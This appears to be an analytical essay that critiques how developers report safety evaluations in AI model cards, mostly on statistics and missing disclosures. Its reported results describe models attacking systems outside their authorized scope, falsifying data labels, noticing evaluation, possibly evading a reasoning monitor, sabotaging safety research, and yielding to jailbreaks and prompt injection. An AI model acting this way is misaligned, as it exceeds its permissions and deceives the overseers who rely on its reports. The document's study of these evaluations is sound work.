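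OpenAI claims in its overview that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at "staying within its authorized scope". The evidence on its launch page is a test in which Astra went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol.

According to the card, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a set of hacking challenges and planted a second, easier route to an answer in the surrounding systems, which were off limits. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden systems 55.4% of the time. The figure on the launch page is 48%, perhaps because the settings or the definition differed. Astra never attacked the forbidden systems.

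Section 8.2.3 doesn't give the number of runs, but Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of them, which requires at least 75 runs. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on Astra's rate of forbidden attacks is therefore at most 3.9%. The bound could be far lower, and readers could calculate it if OpenAI reported the number of runs.

OpenAI includes the counts for UK AISI's results, which are less flattering. The institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where the internet seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (95% interval 9.3% to 15.2%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.05% to 1.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

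OpenAI's claim could therefore read: "Astra stays within its authorized scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not reliably. In our own tests it worked around a warning in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. In UK AISI's simulations it attacked outside targets in 12% of runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 0.4% when they ruled it out."

**Xiaomi.** Xiaomi reports that MiMo, the best of the models it compared, had a safety violation rate of 15.2% on 500 scenarios. That would be 76 violations, with a 95% interval of 12.2% to 18.7%.

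The other percentages don't fit this reading. Xiaomi gives a rate of 25.5% for one of the comparison models, which would be 127.5 of 500 scenarios, so some of the percentages must have a different denominator. Xiaomi may have counted judgments instead of scenarios, since it mentions 14,340 "judgment records", or it may have left out some scenarios for that model.

If the 15.2% refers to scenarios, the claim could read, "MiMo broke our safety rules in 76 of 500 difficult scenarios, or 15.2% (12.2% to 18.7%)." This rate still pools the seven named categories. If the scenarios were spread evenly, each category would have about 71, and a category with 11 violations would have an interval of roughly 8% to 26%.

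Xiaomi's report has other inconsistencies. It names three models but refers to four. In one case study, it reports that MiMo recognized a malicious request, but then reports that every model failed to detect the malicious intent. It also doesn't give MiMo's version number or identify the comparison models, so outsiders can't repeat what Xiaomi calls a "fair and reproducible" comparison.

Still, Xiaomi deserves credit for publishing an unflattering number and repeating it in the conclusion. It describes a phishing request that worked on every model and admits that MiMo's safety training obstructed users more than the other models' training did, two facts that many developers would leave out.

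### Comparisons that may favor the newer model

OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra did much better than the earlier models, but a new model would probably do better on such a test even if it were no more robust.

To see why, suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 5% of all jailbreaks, independently of each other. A test made up only of jailbreaks that beat the old model would give the old model a failure rate of 100% and the new one 5%. OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier models' low scores are "expected" for this reason. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. This helps show that Astra didn't just memorize its training attacks, but it doesn't correct for how OpenAI chose the prompts.

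OpenAI's second jailbreak test is better evidence. Its attackers converse with the model being tested and adapt as they go, so they aren't limited to attacks that beat an older model. OpenAI also kept these attackers out of training. It plots how often the model withstands every attack as the number of attempts grows.

OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for the fixed set. Readers can use these to estimate the sample size even if the number of prompts isn't given. For example, a refusal rate of 98%, plus or minus one percentage point, would imply about 750 independent prompts.

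Differences between judges can also favor a new model. In the Codex simulation, OpenAI gave Astra and Sol the same 54,218 tasks from its own employees. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior by Astra on 34 tasks and by Sol on 73. If the models were equally likely to be flagged, a split this uneven would happen less than once in 1,000 tries. OpenAI reports both counts, so anyone can check this.

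However, the monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehavior. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehavior, it would have to catch only about 42% of Astra's for the two models to be equally bad. A drop that large seems unlikely, so missed misbehavior probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but readers can't rule it out because section 8.6 doesn't include the monitor's detection rate for each model.

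Tests with similar names can differ too. On Gray Swan's prompt injection test, Astra had an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Anthropic's Opus 5 card, as quoted by Schneier on Security, also used a Gray Swan benchmark but reported 20.0% for Sol within 15 attempts. Because the two results for Sol differ, Astra's 8.5% isn't comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%.

Gray Swan calculated the 8.5% by estimating the chance of success within 15 attempts for each harmful behavior and averaging the results, so the 1,810 attacks in OpenAI's version are not the sample size for that figure. A confidence interval would depend mainly on the number of behaviors, which OpenAI doesn't give in its description of the test.

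Yet the test is a clear improvement on OpenAI's earlier reporting. According to VentureBeat, the GPT-5.5 card covered prompt injection only through known attacks on connections to other services. OpenAI has since retired that test because recent models score too well on it. The Astra card also breaks down harmful outcomes in simulated office work into seven types, with and without the rules that tell the model when to ask for approval. With those rules, Astra's overall rate is 3.0%, but its rate is 4.5% for leaking data and zero for destructive actions.

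### How much the outside tests can show

Apollo Research's work on Astra shows why a large number of runs isn't enough. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (interval 0.10% to 0.27%), and Sol did so in 36 of 100. In a further 20,000 runs, the prompts explained the harm that false data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing (upper bound 0.015%).

These bounds are very low, but they apply to one task. Apollo had three days to test a near-final version, and had fast access to its visible reasoning on only two of them. That reasoning often contained statements that Astra was being evaluated, including in about half of the samples at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates are not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that conclusion with the dates and conditions that explain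 it.

UK AISI's simulations have a similar weakness. Other language models generated the responses to Astra's actions, and Astra sometimes correctly noticed inaccuracies. If Astra attacked outside targets only when it knew they weren't real, its attack rate on the real internet might be lower than 60 in 499. The institute is running further experiments to find out.

Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5.5 names Frontier Design and METR as outside testers, and the card's summary reports that external findings agreed with the company's own assessment of the model's ability to do AI research. Neither passage states how long either group had to test the model or whether it was free to publish.

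Even with full access and clear counts, a reader needs to know what result would have changed the developer's decision. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a biology exercise from the newer card in which 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Anthropic decided the model didn't cross its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know how high the numbers would need to be to reverse it.

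### Simula's review of an earlier Anthropic card

Simula compared Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed the documents and did not test the models.

It found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, but those results may still be correct. Outsiders usually can't reproduce attack success rates measured with safeguards off either, because they can attack only the public product. The most practical way to check those rates is to give an independent evaluator special access.

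Simula's comparison of developers is fairly favorable to Anthropic, which disclosed more than the others about how its models compare with competitors' and about test material in its training data. But Simula also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about that material, and it criticized a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to users.

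The most serious criticism concerns results that got worse. Simula points to weaker handling of self-harm, weaker resistance to prompt injection, and a UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. It accuses Anthropic of giving these results little prominence under a reassuring headline, and calls this the clearest sign that the company presented the model as better than the evidence shows. Simula found comparable declines reported in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

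For self-harm, "quietly" seems too harsh. Anthropic mentions the decline in the card's executive summary and says that changes to the Claude app's system prompt had largely dealt with it. The charge is more plausible for prompt injection, because the summary describes resistance to malicious attacks on agents as "broadly comparable" overall, which could be true even if resistance declined on some tests.

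Simula's summary of the sabotage result omits the counts. With equal numbers of runs, seven cases against one would be a sevenfold difference, but a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time if the models behaved identically. Seventy cases against ten would be the same ratio but would leave almost no doubt that the models differ. Critics who report a ratio should therefore give the counts, as developers should.

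### Missing disclosure and missing testing

An entry of "not stated" means that the developer didn't report something in the place checked. The developer may still have done it, or reported it elsewhere.

Developers must already have some of the missing facts, such as the number of runs in OpenAI's hacking test and the denominator of Xiaomi's 15.2%. They failed to disclose these figures, and customers should ask for them.

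Other facts take separate work to establish, so the right question is whether the developer measured them at all. A team can run thousands of attacks without measuring how often its judge is wrong. Xiaomi doesn't report any attempt to remove MiMo's safety training, although anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try. It may have run such a test and left it out, or never run one.

Whole categories can be missing for either reason. The seven categories that Xiaomi lists don't include biological weapons, but the unnamed eighth might. Xiaomi's later *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, the model's page on Hugging Face, describes training a specialized "teacher" model for safety and using it to train the final one. That kind of training requires some way of scoring safety, so Xiaomi has probably measured more than it reports in the evaluation section of *MiMo-V2.5*, its later page for a related model. That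 section has headings only for images and other media, coding and agents, and long documents.

A reviewer should therefore write "Xiaomi doesn't report a test for biological weapons", not "Xiaomi didn't test for biological weapons". For a customer deciding whether to use the model, however, the category counts as untested until the developer provides a result, because an unpublished test gives the customer no evidence of safety.

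Change logs raise the same issue on a smaller scale. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test. It dated the correction and gave the reason, which is good practice. But the log doesn't include the old scores, so readers can't see how much the mistake changed the results. Anthropic's log for Opus 4.6 gives both the old and new scores for several corrections, including one from 70.7% to 70.6%.

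Reviewers who score cards also should not reward omissions. OpenAI disclosed that Apollo had only three days, which critics can fairly call too short. Xiaomi mentions no outside testers, so critics have no schedule to judge. If a scoring system deducts points for Apollo's three days but none for a blank entry, a developer can raise its score by disclosing less. Reviewers should therefore deduct at least as many points for a blank entry as for the weakest answer a developer could have given.
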